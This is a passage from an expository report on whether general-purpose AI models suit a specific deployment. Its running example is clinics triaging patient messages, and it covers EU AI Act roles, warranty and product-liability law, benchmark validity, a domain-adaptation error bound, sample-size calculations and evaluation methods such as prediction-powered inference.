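The Act counts systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, and medical device law can bring other systems into the category. If sorting the clinics' messages counts as high-risk and the software company sells its product for that purpose, the company is the provider and the clinics are deployers. If the clinics' staff instead wrote their own prompt for a general assistant, the clinics could become the provider.

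As deployers of a high-risk system, the clinics would have to follow the provider's instructions. Teichmann adds that they would need to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and stop using it if it posed a risk. The limits stated in the system's instructions would therefore be binding, but a warning in the model's card would bind the clinics under this rule only if the software company included it in those instructions.

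Fine-tuning can also make a company the provider of a new general-purpose model. Teichmann considers the threshold for this unclear. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that a company becomes a provider if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, an amount few deployers would approach.

**Open models.** Mojica-Hanke and colleagues explain that providers of free and open-source models don't have to supply the technical documentation or the information for integrators. They still need the copyright policy and the training-data summary. The exemption doesn't cover the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Teichmann defends the exemption, arguing that developers can't control how people use a model once its weights are released, but he notes uncertainty about how open a model must be to qualify.

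A developer that drops its use restrictions may find it easier to qualify for the open-source exemption. If it qualifies, it has to give less information to the integrators who build on its model. Integrators are then freer to use the model for a new task, but they may lose documents that would help them judge whether it is suitable.

The Act's obligations apply in stages, and the EU has recently postponed those for high-risk systems.

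| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 1, 2024 | The Act entered into force |
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| August 2, 2026 | Transparency rules, for example on telling people that they are dealing with an AI system; the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 |
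| 2027–2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems, originally due earlier |

In December 2026, a European integrator can already demand information about many general-purpose models, but the duties that come with turning a general assistant into a high-risk system do not apply yet.

### Warranties and defective products

Fitness for a particular purpose is also an old idea in commercial law. US states have adopted much the same rule from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law, and New York's version is on the New York State Senate's *Implied Warranty* page. A seller gives an implied warranty of fitness if it has reason to know what particular purpose the buyer needs the goods for, and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill or judgment to choose suitable goods.

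The developer of a general model will seldom meet these conditions, because it usually doesn't know what a customer wants the model for. The software company would be more likely to meet them if the clinics described their problem and relied on the company to choose a model. Even then, the rule covers sales of goods. US courts have not treated all software as goods, and downloading a free model may not count as a sale.

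Sellers can also exclude the warranty. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties* gives the usual rule that the exclusion must be in writing and conspicuous, which is why disclaimers are so often in capital letters. According to the official comment in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, the purpose is to protect buyers from unexpected disclaimers.

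In its Gemma terms, Google disclaims any warranty of fitness for a particular purpose and makes users "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness" of using the model. The MIT License contains a similar warranty disclaimer. Both documents leave the whole fitness-for-purpose argument to the user.

Explicit promises are harder to take back. Under the same Minnesota statute, a disclaimer has no effect to the extent that it can't reasonably be reconciled with an express warranty, although rules about evidence outside the written contract can affect the outcome. The clinics would therefore benefit from writing the 1% limit on missed urgent messages into their contract, along with how they will measure it.

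European product liability law protects people whether or not they have signed a contract. The new Product Liability Directive covers products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software was a product. The new directive expressly includes software, and therefore AI systems, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

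An injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive also allows courts to order companies to disclose evidence and to presume a defect in some cases, such as when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If a defect in the message sorter delayed a patient's treatment and made the illness worse, the patient could claim against the software company. The model's developer could also be liable if it had supplied the model commercially as a component and the model was defective.

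Stated use limits only partly protect manufacturers under these rules. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court considers both how the manufacturer presented it, including any warnings, and how people could reasonably be expected to use it. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer can't escape liability just by listing every conceivable side effect. A manufacturer also can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

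The directive mainly concerns death, injury, and damage to property and data. If a bank wrongly refuses someone a loan because it relied on an unsuitable model, that person would generally need another legal basis for a claim, such as discrimination law.

### Who should carry the burden

Lawyers and researchers disagree about how to divide this work between developers and deployers. Teichmann proposes dividing it according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Developers control training and can foresee general problems, such as a language model's tendency to produce false information. Deployers control who uses the system, for what, and whether a person checks the results. He therefore assigns documentation and basic safety to developers, and oversight and risk management in the particular setting to those who adapt or deploy the model.

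One reason to ask more of developers is that a single developer may supply thousands of deployers, and it would be wasteful for each to investigate the same weakness. A small clinic may also lack the staff to test a model properly. Disclaimers such as Google's leave the decision about fitness to users who may know much less than the developer.

Raman and colleagues, by contrast, want deployers to test for fairness locally because uses are hard to foresee. They reject the common view that careful selection of training data can ensure fair results everywhere. Researchers don't yet understand well enough how a developer's choices affect people further down the chain. Raman and colleagues would have developers pay for research on that question and disclose whom they supply, and would have deployers reveal more about their users. They also want to limit the burden on companies with few resources.

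Much of the dispute depends on how well a developer's knowledge of its model predicts how the model will behave on a deployer's task. If general tests predicted this reliably, developers could do most of the testing once for everyone. The less reliable those predictions are, the more each deployer has to find out for itself, and the stronger its claim to what the developer already knows.

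## What general test results show about a new task

The most common argument for using a general model on a new task is that it did well on a respected test, usually a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or cases with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. If benchmark scores reliably predicted performance on other tasks, deployers would have little left to check themselves.

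For the clinics in the running example, the argument might go like this:

1. The model answered 95% of the questions on a medical exam correctly.
2. A model that can do this has good medical judgment.
3. A model with good medical judgment will sort our patients' messages well.
4. A system that sorts messages that well is good enough for us to use.

A sales pitch may contain only the exam result and the conclusion that the clinics should buy the system, but each step between the two needs its own evidence.

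### Kane's account of validity

Michael Kane, an American specialist in educational testing, worked out how to examine such arguments when the test-takers are people. He holds that validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores, not to the test itself, much as Parker judges a model adequate only for a purpose. In his view, anyone who proposes a use should write out each inference from the score to the decision and then look for evidence for each one.

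| Inference | What it assumes | How it could fail for the clinics |
|---|---|---|
| From score to skill | The model would do as well on other questions that need the same skill | The exam questions were in its training data |
| From skill to performance in use | The job needs that skill, and the skill holds up under working conditions | Patients write short messages and leave out symptoms |
| From performance to a decision | That level of performance is good enough, given what errors cost | The system misses 3% of urgent messages, and the limit is 1% |

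Strong evidence for one inference can't make up for missing evidence for another. Even if the clinics proved that the model had excellent medical knowledge, they would not know how it handles a message that says only "feeling weird again".

Exams work fairly well for people partly because examiners can assume experience and abilities that the exam doesn't test. Someone who passes a medical exam has usually also treated patients under supervision, and can be expected to ask what a patient means by "weird". A language model with the same score may lack abilities that nearly every human with that score has, so the score supports a weaker conclusion about the model.

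### Whether the score reflects the skill

A test's construct is what it is supposed to measure, such as clinical reasoning, and its construct validity is how well it measures that. A benchmark can fall short because it covers only part of the construct or because something else affects the scores.

A study from the US hospital group Mass General Brigham shows how a test result can cover only part of a task. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, the researchers gave 29 standardized clinical cases to 21 general language models in 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4. They revealed each case in stages, and medical students scored the answers at every stage against a standard medical manual. All the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at differential diagnosis, which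 means listing the conditions that could explain what is known so far.

A benchmark that scored only the final diagnosis would have made these models look like strong clinical reasoners. The clinics would have particular reason to worry, because whoever sorts a patient's first message has to consider what might be wrong before there are any test results. Twenty-nine cases are too few to measure the weakness precisely, and several of the models have since been superseded. But the study shows that a single score can hide a large difference between two parts of the same skill.

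Leaked test questions can also inflate a score. Many benchmark questions appear on the internet with their answers, and a model trained on them may reproduce an answer instead of working it out. Suppose 40% of a benchmark's questions have leaked, and a model gets 90% of those right but 60% of the others. Its score will be 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 60% = 72%, 12 points higher than it would get on new questions of the same difficulty.

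Outsiders can seldom search the training data for leaked test questions. They can write new questions of similar difficulty and see whether the score drops, though it is hard to be sure the new questions aren't harder. Developers can search the data, but looking for exact copies isn't enough, since a paraphrase or an online discussion of the answer can also help the model.

A model's score on a leaked benchmark is poor evidence of the skill being tested, though the model may still have that skill. The clinics have an advantage because their patients' messages have presumably never been on the public internet, so a model is unlikely to have trained on them unless the clinics or a supplier passed them on.

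### A mathematical limit on error in a new setting

Even an accurate score measures performance only on the benchmark's questions. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) worked out what else is needed to predict a model's error on different data. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on one group's email and then used by a new person who receives different email.

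Their theorem covers tasks with two possible answers, such as urgent and routine. They call the old setting the source and the new one the target. Each consists of a distribution of inputs, meaning how often each kind of message turns up, and a rule that gives the correct labels. Leaving aside an allowance for limited samples, the result for a classifier *h* is:

target error of *h* ≤ source error of *h* + ½*d* + λ

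**Source error** is the share of cases in the old setting that the classifier gets wrong. If the clinics treat a benchmark as the source, this is 100% minus the model's accuracy on the benchmark.

**The distance, *d*,** measures how much the inputs in the two settings differ for a given family of classifiers. Two classifiers in the family may disagree more often in one setting than in the other, and ½*d* is the largest such gap in disagreement rates for any pair. For example, two classifiers might treat misspelled descriptions of chest pain differently. If they disagree on 1% of benchmark questions but 15% of patients' messages, ½*d* is at least 14 percentage points.

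**The joint error, λ,** is the lowest sum of errors in the old and new settings that any single classifier in the family can achieve. It is large when no single classifier can do well in both settings, which happens if people label the same message differently in each. If the benchmark's makers label a message about a three-day fever "routine" and the clinics label it "urgent", any classifier will be wrong about it in one of the two settings.

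The proof is short. Let *h\** be the classifier with the lowest total error.

- In the new setting, *h* can be wrong only where *h\** is wrong or where the two disagree. Its error is therefore at most the error of *h\** plus their rate of disagreement.
- By the definition of the distance, their rate of disagreement in the new setting is at most ½*d* higher than in the old one.
- In the old setting, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their source errors.

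Adding these up gives the source error of *h*, plus ½*d*, plus λ, which is the sum of the two errors of *h\**. With a source error of 3%, a ½*d* of 14% and a λ of 2%, the classifier would be wrong on at most 19% of cases in the new setting. It might do much better, since 19% is only an upper limit.

The clinics' limit of 1% of urgent messages is only 0.02% of all messages. The theorem limits total error regardless of which messages the errors affect, so it can guarantee the clinics' limit only if its three terms add up to less than 0.02%.

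### Why a deployer can't work out the limit

The clinics could roughly estimate only one of the three terms, the source error, from the model's published score. Even that would require a benchmark that had urgent and routine labels, contained no leaked questions, and was run with the prompt the clinics intend to use.

In principle, the distance can be estimated without labels. Ben-David and colleagues suggest mixing examples from the two settings and training a classifier to tell which setting each came from. The settings are close, as measured by that kind of classifier, if it does no better than chance, and far apart if it succeeds easily.

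To use the theorem, though, the clinics would have to measure the distance for a family of classifiers that includes the model itself. When a developer keeps a model's parameters and design secret, the clinics can't define that family. Very flexible families also need huge samples. The full theorem adds this allowance for chance variation in the samples:

4 × √[(2*v* ln(2*m*) + ln(2/δ)) / *m*]

Here *m* is the number of unlabeled examples from each setting, and δ is the accepted probability that the limit fails. The VC dimension, *v*, measures the family's flexibility. It is the largest number of examples that classifiers in the family can label in every possible way.

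Even a small family of classifiers makes the allowance very large. Basu and colleagues represented each patient message as 768 numbers. The simplest classifiers for such data, which weight each number and compare the total with a threshold, have a VC dimension of 769. With 10,000 messages from each setting and a δ of 5%, the allowance is 494 percentage points, although no classifier can be wrong more than 100% of the time. With a million messages from each, it is still 60 points. Language models with billions of adjustable parameters are far more flexible, so their allowance would be even larger.

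Estimating λ requires correct labels from the new setting. But if the clinics had enough labeled messages for that, they could measure the model's error on them directly and would not need the theorem.

The theorem allows for the worst case, and models often transfer far better than it guarantees, so a bound too loose to be useful is not evidence that a model will fail. The theorem is more helpful for identifying two assumptions people make when they treat a benchmark score as a forecast. One is that the new inputs resemble the old ones in every respect that matters to the model, and the other is that people in both settings would agree on the right answers. Ben-David and colleagues also show how labeled examples from the new task can replace these assumptions. When a developer trains on a mixture of old and new labeled examples, the distance and λ matter less as the new examples get more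 weight, and they drop out of the bound entirely when only the new examples are used.

### Experiments in which scores and use came apart

The standard measure for speech recognition is word error rate, which is the number of words a system replaced, left out or added, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. All words count equally, so leaving out an "um" raises the error rate as much as leaving out a "not".

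*Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this measure reflects safety in automatic note-taking for doctors. The researchers used about 52 hours of recordings from 272 simulated consultations. OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 transcribed the speech, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 language model turned each transcript into a structured note with one of three urgency levels. The researchers then added background noise to the same recordings and ran them again with the same settings, so that any difference had to come from the noise.

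OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rated each note from 1 to 5 against a reference that physicians had checked. A rating of 1 or 2 counted as unsafe and meant the note contained at least one major error that could plausibly increase the patient's risk.

The mildest level of steady background noise, from offices, cafeterias and traffic, raised the word error rate from 16.54% to 17.25%, or about seven more errors per thousand words. The number of unsafe notes doubled, from 37 of 272 (13.6%) to 74 (27.2%). At the loudest level, the word error rate was only 20.6%, but 40.4% of the notes were unsafe.

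An error of a few words can change the meaning of a consultation. In examples from the study, the software changed pain lasting two hours to pain lasting two days, and recorded that a patient who could climb three or four flights of stairs without getting breathless could manage only three or four steps. It also dropped "don't" from a patient's statement about not seeing a rash.

The urgency levels were also a poor warning sign. With mild noise, they matched those from the clean recordings in 93% of cases. A hospital that monitored only the word error rate and the stability of the urgency levels might have concluded that the noise was harmless.

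The exact rates may not carry over to real hospitals. The patients were actors, the researchers added the noise artificially, and a language model rated the notes. GPT-5.2 drafted the reference, which the physicians then corrected. Slightly fewer notes were unsafe at the middle noise level than at the mildest. Still, any general bias in the ratings would affect clean and noisy recordings alike, so it is unlikely to explain a doubling.

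Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) found in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* that word error rate can mislead in both directions. They tested 20 speech models on recordings that included medical conversations, court proceedings and air traffic control, and counted how often the models produced text unrelated to what anybody said. In one case, a Whisper model turned "hungry action hippos fruit" into "Humm reaction in hippos fruit?", which has a word error rate of 75% but sounds recognizably similar to the original. In another, "ripped ocean jumper" came out as "Thank you.", which looks harmless but has no connection to the recording.

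They also measured how far each set of recordings differed from LibriSpeech, a widely used collection of audiobook readings. The correlation between this distance and the rate of invented text was 0.91, where 1 is a perfect relationship. This gives some practical support to the idea behind the theorem's distance term, even though the two measures are different. A deployer whose recordings are unlike the test data should expect more invented text, but can't work out how much more from a correlation across datasets.

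A model can also perform worse when people use it than when it is tested alone. In the University of Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, members of the public using language models did 60 points worse at naming a relevant condition than the same models did alone. The scenarios were the same, so neither leaked test questions nor a lack of medical knowledge can explain the difference. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but a test that gives the model a complete description of the case can't show whether they are.

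### The case for trusting general ability

Despite these failures, broad ability often carries over to new tasks. General models now often beat models built for a single job, and some do well at tasks that nobody had in mind during training. A deployer could reasonably argue that a model good at many demanding tasks will probably be good at a new one.

Microsoft's work on medical diagnosis is among the best evidence for this view. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates language models as they work through a case. An early account, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the system as a way of organizing off-the-shelf models. It also introduces a benchmark made from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The test-taker, human or AI, must decide what to ask, which medical tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis.

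Microsoft published newer results in *Science* in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these figures:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the journal | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

This is much stronger evidence of skill than a multiple-choice exam, because the system had to find the relevant information itself. The journal prints its cases with their diagnoses, so some may have leaked into the underlying models' training data. But leaks from the journal would not explain the 80% score on the separate set of emergency cases.

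The results show less about how the system would perform in a clinic. In the simulation, the system could get accurate information by asking for it. Real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and stop replying, and the Oxford study showed how much that can matter. The journal's cases also all have unusual diagnoses, so they can't show how often the system would alarm somebody with a cold or order unnecessary tests for a healthy person.

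The comparison with physicians also has limits. EconoTimes notes that Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, not with the teams of specialists who would normally handle such cases. Access to references alone raised the physicians' score by 14 points, so the size of the AI system's lead depends heavily on the conditions in which the physicians worked. The study also did not measure the quality of treatment or patient outcomes. Microsoft plans to study the system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will interact with it and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones.

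Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, came closer to practice by using real emergency department cases. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess found that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, praised the paper but thought its press release was too optimistic. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, he pointed out that the model gave second opinions on possible diagnoses but did not make decisions in real time or manage patients' care.

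Together, the two studies are good evidence that general models do more than repeat medical facts. They would justify a clinic in trying such a model, but they don't measure the model's error rate on the clinic's own messages.

### From performance to a decision

Even if a model performed as well in the clinics as on a benchmark, the clinics would still have to decide whether that was good enough. A different mix of cases can by itself change the pattern of errors in practice.

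Suppose half the messages in a benchmark are urgent, and a system catches 99% of the urgent ones and wrongly flags 5% of the routine ones. Its accuracy is 97%, and about 95% of its alerts are correct. Now suppose it has the same two rates on 10,000 of the clinics' messages, 200 of them urgent. It catches 198 of the urgent messages and wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 routine ones. Only 29% of its alerts are correct, although it recognizes each kind of message as well as it did before.

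Whether this is acceptable depends partly on how staff would use the system. They would have 688 messages to read first instead of 10,000, which could help them greatly. But if they came to expect most alerts to be false, they might read them less carefully. The system would also miss exactly 1% of urgent messages, and the clinics had insisted on fewer than 1%. Acceptability also depends on how much a missed stroke matters compared with an hour of a nurse's time, which no benchmark can determine.

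A comparison with people isn't enough to decide this either. Microsoft's system diagnosed hard cases better than generalist physicians working alone, but staff at the clinics now read every message and can call the patient. The clinics would need to know how often this process fails before they could call a new one an improvement.

Benchmarks are most useful earlier, when a deployer is choosing which models to examine more closely. A bad result on an easy and relevant test is often more informative than a good one. If a model misses urgent cases when the descriptions are clear and complete, the clinics have little reason to expect it to do better on vague messages, unless a different prompt or fine-tuning fixes the problem.

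Even a ranking can be wrong for a particular job. Of Basu and colleagues' two prompts, the one that scored higher on the scripted cases did worse on real messages, so a clinic that chose by those scores would have picked the worse prompt for real messages.

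## Defining the use and testing the model on it

The clinics have to test a general model on their own messages to find out whether it suits them. They need to test a claim that could turn out to be false. "The model is good at sorting messages" is too vague because it doesn't specify whose messages, who acts on the labels, or how good the sorting must be.

### Turning a use into a testable claim

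The clinics might specify their use like this:

| Element | Specification (invented) |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Messages in English from adult patients, except those about scheduling or billing |
| Users | Nurses and front-desk staff |
| Operating conditions | Weekday office hours, one message at a time, no access to medical records |
| What the output decides | If the system marks a message urgent, a nurse calls within 30 minutes; otherwise a nurse reads it by the end of the day |
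| Cost of a missed urgent message | Hours of delay for someone who may be having a stroke |
| Cost of a false alarm | A few minutes of a nurse's time, and perhaps less attention to the next alert |
| Comparator | Staff reading every message in order of arrival |
| Acceptance criteria | 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 1% of urgent messages and flags fewer than 10% of routine ones |

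The inputs and operating conditions determine which messages belong in the test. A system that passed on English weekday messages would still be untested on Spanish messages or messages that arrive at night.

What a failed test means depends on what the system would replace. If staff currently miss 4% of urgent messages, a system that misses 2% would exceed the clinics' limit but still do better than staff. At night, when nobody reads the messages, even a mediocre system might help. The clinics therefore need to decide whether they want the system to meet a fixed standard or to improve on what they have now. If they want an improvement, they also need to measure their staff on the same messages.

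An acceptance criterion is a measurable threshold that the system must meet. The clinics have to set theirs before testing, because anyone who sees the results first can choose a threshold that the system passes. Basu and colleagues, who tested several systems on messages from Medicaid patients, based their 80% targets for a system working without a physician on an earlier trial of IDx-DR. IDx-DR detects diabetic eye disease and was the first autonomous AI diagnostic device authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration. Its makers had to show that it caught more than 85% of cases and cleared more than 82.5% of patients without the disease. Borrowing a threshold makes it harder to choose a convenient one, but missing a heart attack does a different amount of harm from missing eye disease, so the clinics need their own reason for choosing 1%.

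They also have to say whether only the measured rate must meet the threshold or the whole confidence interval must. The simple classifier that passed as a first screen in the Medicaid study caught 141 of 165 hazards, or 85.5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 90%, so the true rate could be slightly below the 80% threshold.

The same study lets a clinic weigh the two kinds of error against each other. The first screen missed 12 hazards per 1,000 messages and raised 729 alerts. A more cautious workflow missed 5 and raised 878. If a clinic switched to it, clinicians would read 149 more messages to catch 7 more hazards, or about 21 messages per hazard. The switch makes sense if missing a hazard is worse than reading 21 extra messages, and most clinicians would probably agree that it is.

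### How many messages the test needs

Let *m* be the system's true miss rate, meaning the share of urgent messages that it would mark routine in the long run. If the test contains *n* urgent messages and the system misses each with the same probability, independently of the others, the binomial distribution gives the probability of exactly *k* misses:

P(*k* misses) = *n*! / [*k*! (*n* − *k*)!] × *m*^*k* × (1 − *m*)^(*n* − *k*)

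For 95% confidence that the miss rate is under 1%, the clinics need a test that a system with a miss rate of 1% or more would pass at most 5% of the time. Suppose they allow no misses. A system that misses exactly 1% gets through *n* urgent messages without a miss with probability 0.99^*n*, so they need:

0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

That means 299 urgent messages. If they allow one miss, they have to add the probability of exactly one:

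0.99^*n* + *n* × 0.01 × 0.99^(*n* − 1) ≤ 0.05

The smallest *n* that satisfies this is 473. With two misses allowed, it is 628.

Since only 2% of messages are urgent, somebody has to label about 50 messages to find each urgent one. The test can also reject good systems, as the last two columns show.

| Misses allowed | Urgent messages needed | Messages to label | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
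|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 15,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | about 24,000 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | about 31,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 12 | about 1,940 | about 97,000 | 82% | over 99% |

A system that misses 0.5% of urgent messages has half the miss rate the clinics allow, yet it would fail the no-miss test 78% of the time (1 − 0.995^299). To give it at least an 80% chance of passing, the clinics would have to label nearly 100,000 messages. If a system failed the smaller test, they would learn little about whether it was bad or had failed by chance.

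The number of urgent messages also varies from batch to batch, so the clinics should plan to label about 16,400 messages to be 95% sure of finding 299 urgent ones. Testing their ceiling on false alarms requires no additional messages, because almost all of those 16,400 are routine.

Searching old messages for phrases such as "chest pain" is a poor shortcut because it would select the urgent messages that are easiest to recognize. Checking only the messages that the system marked routine, where the misses are, would save the clinics almost no labeling. If the system flags 688 of every 10,000 messages, as in the earlier example, fewer than 2 of the remaining 9,312 may be urgent, and confirming so low a rate would take about 14,000 labeled messages.

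The calculation also assumes that the labels are correct. If physicians wrongly labeled one routine message "urgent", a perfect system would fail the no-miss test for marking it routine. In the Medicaid study, three physicians labeled the messages without seeing the systems' answers or one another's. The majority label was used, and a senior physician settled the remaining cases. The three physicians' initial agreement on whether a message described a hazard was 0.82, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is high for medical judgments, but it leaves enough doubt to matter when a single miss fails a system.

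Messages from the same patient aren't fully independent either. If one patient sends ten oddly worded messages and the system misses them all, the clinics have learned about only one way of writing. They could count patients instead of messages, or limit how many messages each patient contributes.

### When the claim must hold for each group

A system can perform well on average and still serve one group of patients badly. If it misses 0.4% of urgent messages from 90% of patients and 5.4% from the remaining 10%, its overall miss rate is 0.9%, which meets the clinics' limit.

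To make the claim for each group, the clinics need 299 urgent messages from that group, with no misses. With four groups of equal size, they must label about 60,000 messages. If a group sends 10% of the messages, the clinics must collect about 150,000 to test it, but they need to label only that group's share.

Good systems also fail more often when every group must pass. A system with a true miss rate of 0.1% in every group would pass all four tests only 30% of the time (0.74 to the fourth power), and one with a miss rate of 0.5% would almost never pass. It becomes easier for a bad system to pass when someone tests many groups and reports only those in which it did well, not when every group is required to pass.

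Real samples are often far too small for such tests. Of the 1,679 patients in the Medicaid study, 62 were Hispanic and 19 were American Indian or Alaska Native. At the study's average rates, those 19 patients would have sent about two hazardous messages in total. Basu and colleagues therefore call their results by group descriptive. Even if a model caught all 20 urgent messages in a test, that would rule out only miss rates above 14%.

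The clinics can run fewer tests by choosing in advance the groups for which they have a reason, such as language, age or literacy, to expect different errors. If a group is too small to test, they can have a nurse read its messages immediately, or say openly that they have no evidence for that group. Raman and colleagues add that unfairness can arise from how an organization uses a model's output. For example, nurses might dismiss one group's alerts more readily than another's, even if the model's miss rates are equal for both.

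### Testing the whole configuration

A test result applies to the whole system that produced it: the model version, the prompt, any retrieved documents, the alert threshold, and the people who act on the output. Changing any other part can change the result as much as changing the model.

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) audits language models as labelers. A Mistral model in the audit had to judge whether texts opposed abortion. It labeled 37.1% of them as opposed when the prompt stressed safety and 53.9% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The correct share, according to human labels, was 67.5%. Both prompts were reasonable choices, so the audit recommends treating the model and prompt together as the measuring instrument.

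Replacing a model with an equally accurate one isn't safe either. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models on a broad set of multiple-choice questions and found that those with more than 60% accuracy disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions. Two systems with the same miss rate could therefore miss different patients' messages.

In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often such choices lead researchers to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labeling tasks from published social science and ran 18 models on them with various prompts, producing 13 million labels. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. Labels from the most capable models led to wrong conclusions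 for about 31% of the hypotheses, and labels from the smallest models did so for about half.

By choosing among the models and a handful of reworded prompts, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false finding for 94.4% of the hypotheses in which the human labels showed no effect. Yet prompt style explained less than 1% of the variation in risk that they could account for. These results are compatible because no style was reliably safer, but a small change could alter a result that was already close to the threshold of statistical significance. Closeness to that threshold was the best predictor of error. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but a clinic whose system misses close to 1% of urgent messages is in the same position as a researcher with a borderline result.

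The test messages must be separate from those used to develop the prompt. Suppose the software company tries 20 prompts on the same 299 urgent messages, and each prompt has a true miss rate of 1%. Each then has a 5% chance of missing none of them. If the prompts' errors were independent, the chance that at least one prompt would miss none would be 64% (1 − 0.95^20). Errors overlap in practice, so the real chance would be lower, but the winning prompt's score would still be partly due to luck.

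Basu and colleagues set their alert thresholds on 710 messages kept out of both training and the final test, and froze the thresholds before running the systems on the test messages. They also checked for patients with messages in both the training and test sets, and found 41. The clinics should do the same, because a prompt tuned on a patient's earlier messages may work unusually well on that patient's later ones.

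Human reviewers are part of the configuration too, and the clinics can measure their contribution only by testing them together with the system. Multiplying the separate error rates would work only if a nurse were as good at the messages the system missed as at any others. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why a similar assumption fails for pairs of independently written programs: some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one program makes a failure by the other more likely. Similarly, a message like "feeling weird again" is hard for both a model and a nurse. Suppose the system misses 3% of urgent messages and a nurse reading alone misses 20%. Multiplying these rates gives 0.6% missed by both, but if the nurse misses 60% of the messages that the system missed, the actual figure is 1.8%.

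### Getting more from fewer labels

Prediction-powered inference combines a small set of human labels with a model's answers on a much larger set of cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the model's average answer on the unlabeled cases and correct it by the average error on the labeled ones. With *N* unlabeled and *n* labeled cases, the estimate of an average is:

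estimate = (mean answer on the *N* unlabeled cases) − (mean of [answer − correct label] on the *n* labeled cases)

The 95% confidence interval is:

estimate ± 1.96 × √(*V*_error / *n* + *V*_answer / *N*)

*V*_error is the variance of the model's errors, and *V*_answer is the variance of its answers. With labels alone, the interval would be ± 1.96 × √(*V*_label / *n*). When *N* is large, the model therefore narrows the interval if its errors vary less than the labels do.

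For example, the clinics might need to know what share of messages is urgent to plan their test. They have 5,000 labeled messages and 100,000 unlabeled ones. If the true share is 2%, labels alone would give a margin of error of ±0.39 percentage points. A model that catches 90% of urgent messages and wrongly flags 0.2% of routine ones would reduce this to ±0.19 points, as good as labeling nearly 20,000 messages.

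Now suppose they use the system from the earlier example, which catches 99% of urgent messages but wrongly flags 5% of routine ones. It flags 6.88% of all messages, which is 4.88 points too high according to the labeled sample. The corrected estimate is still 2%, but the margin grows to ±0.62 points, wider than with labels alone. So a system that is better for triage can be worse for estimation. *PPI++* (2023) refines the method by adapting to the quality of the predictions, so that poor predictions no longer widen the interval.

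The basic method requires the labeled and unlabeled messages to come from the same population, and the clinics can't reuse labeled messages that helped shape the model or its prompt. Baumann and colleagues found that two related correction methods reduced false findings to the intended rate but made researchers miss real effects more often, by up to 60 percentage points. Using only 100 human labels produced false findings about 10% of the time, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction.

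Such methods would help the clinics little with the 1% limit on misses. The model supplying the extra answers would have to recognize the urgent messages that the system missed, and if it could do that reliably, the clinics should use it to sort the messages instead.

### When a model can grade the answers

Another way to save labels is to let a model replace some of the people who provide them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether this is justified, using at least three people and 50 to 100 cases that all of them label. It works as follows:

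1. Set aside one person, *j*, and compare both *j* and the model with the remaining people on every case.
2. Calculate ρ_model, the share of cases in which the model agrees with the others at least as well as *j* does, and ρ_*j*, the share in which *j* agrees with them at least as well as the model does. Ties count toward both.
3. The model beats *j* if ρ_model > ρ_*j* − ε by a statistically significant amount. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the people are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers.
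4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with some form of prompting. Success also varied within a task. When rating images of skin lesions, the models passed the test for features involving color but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

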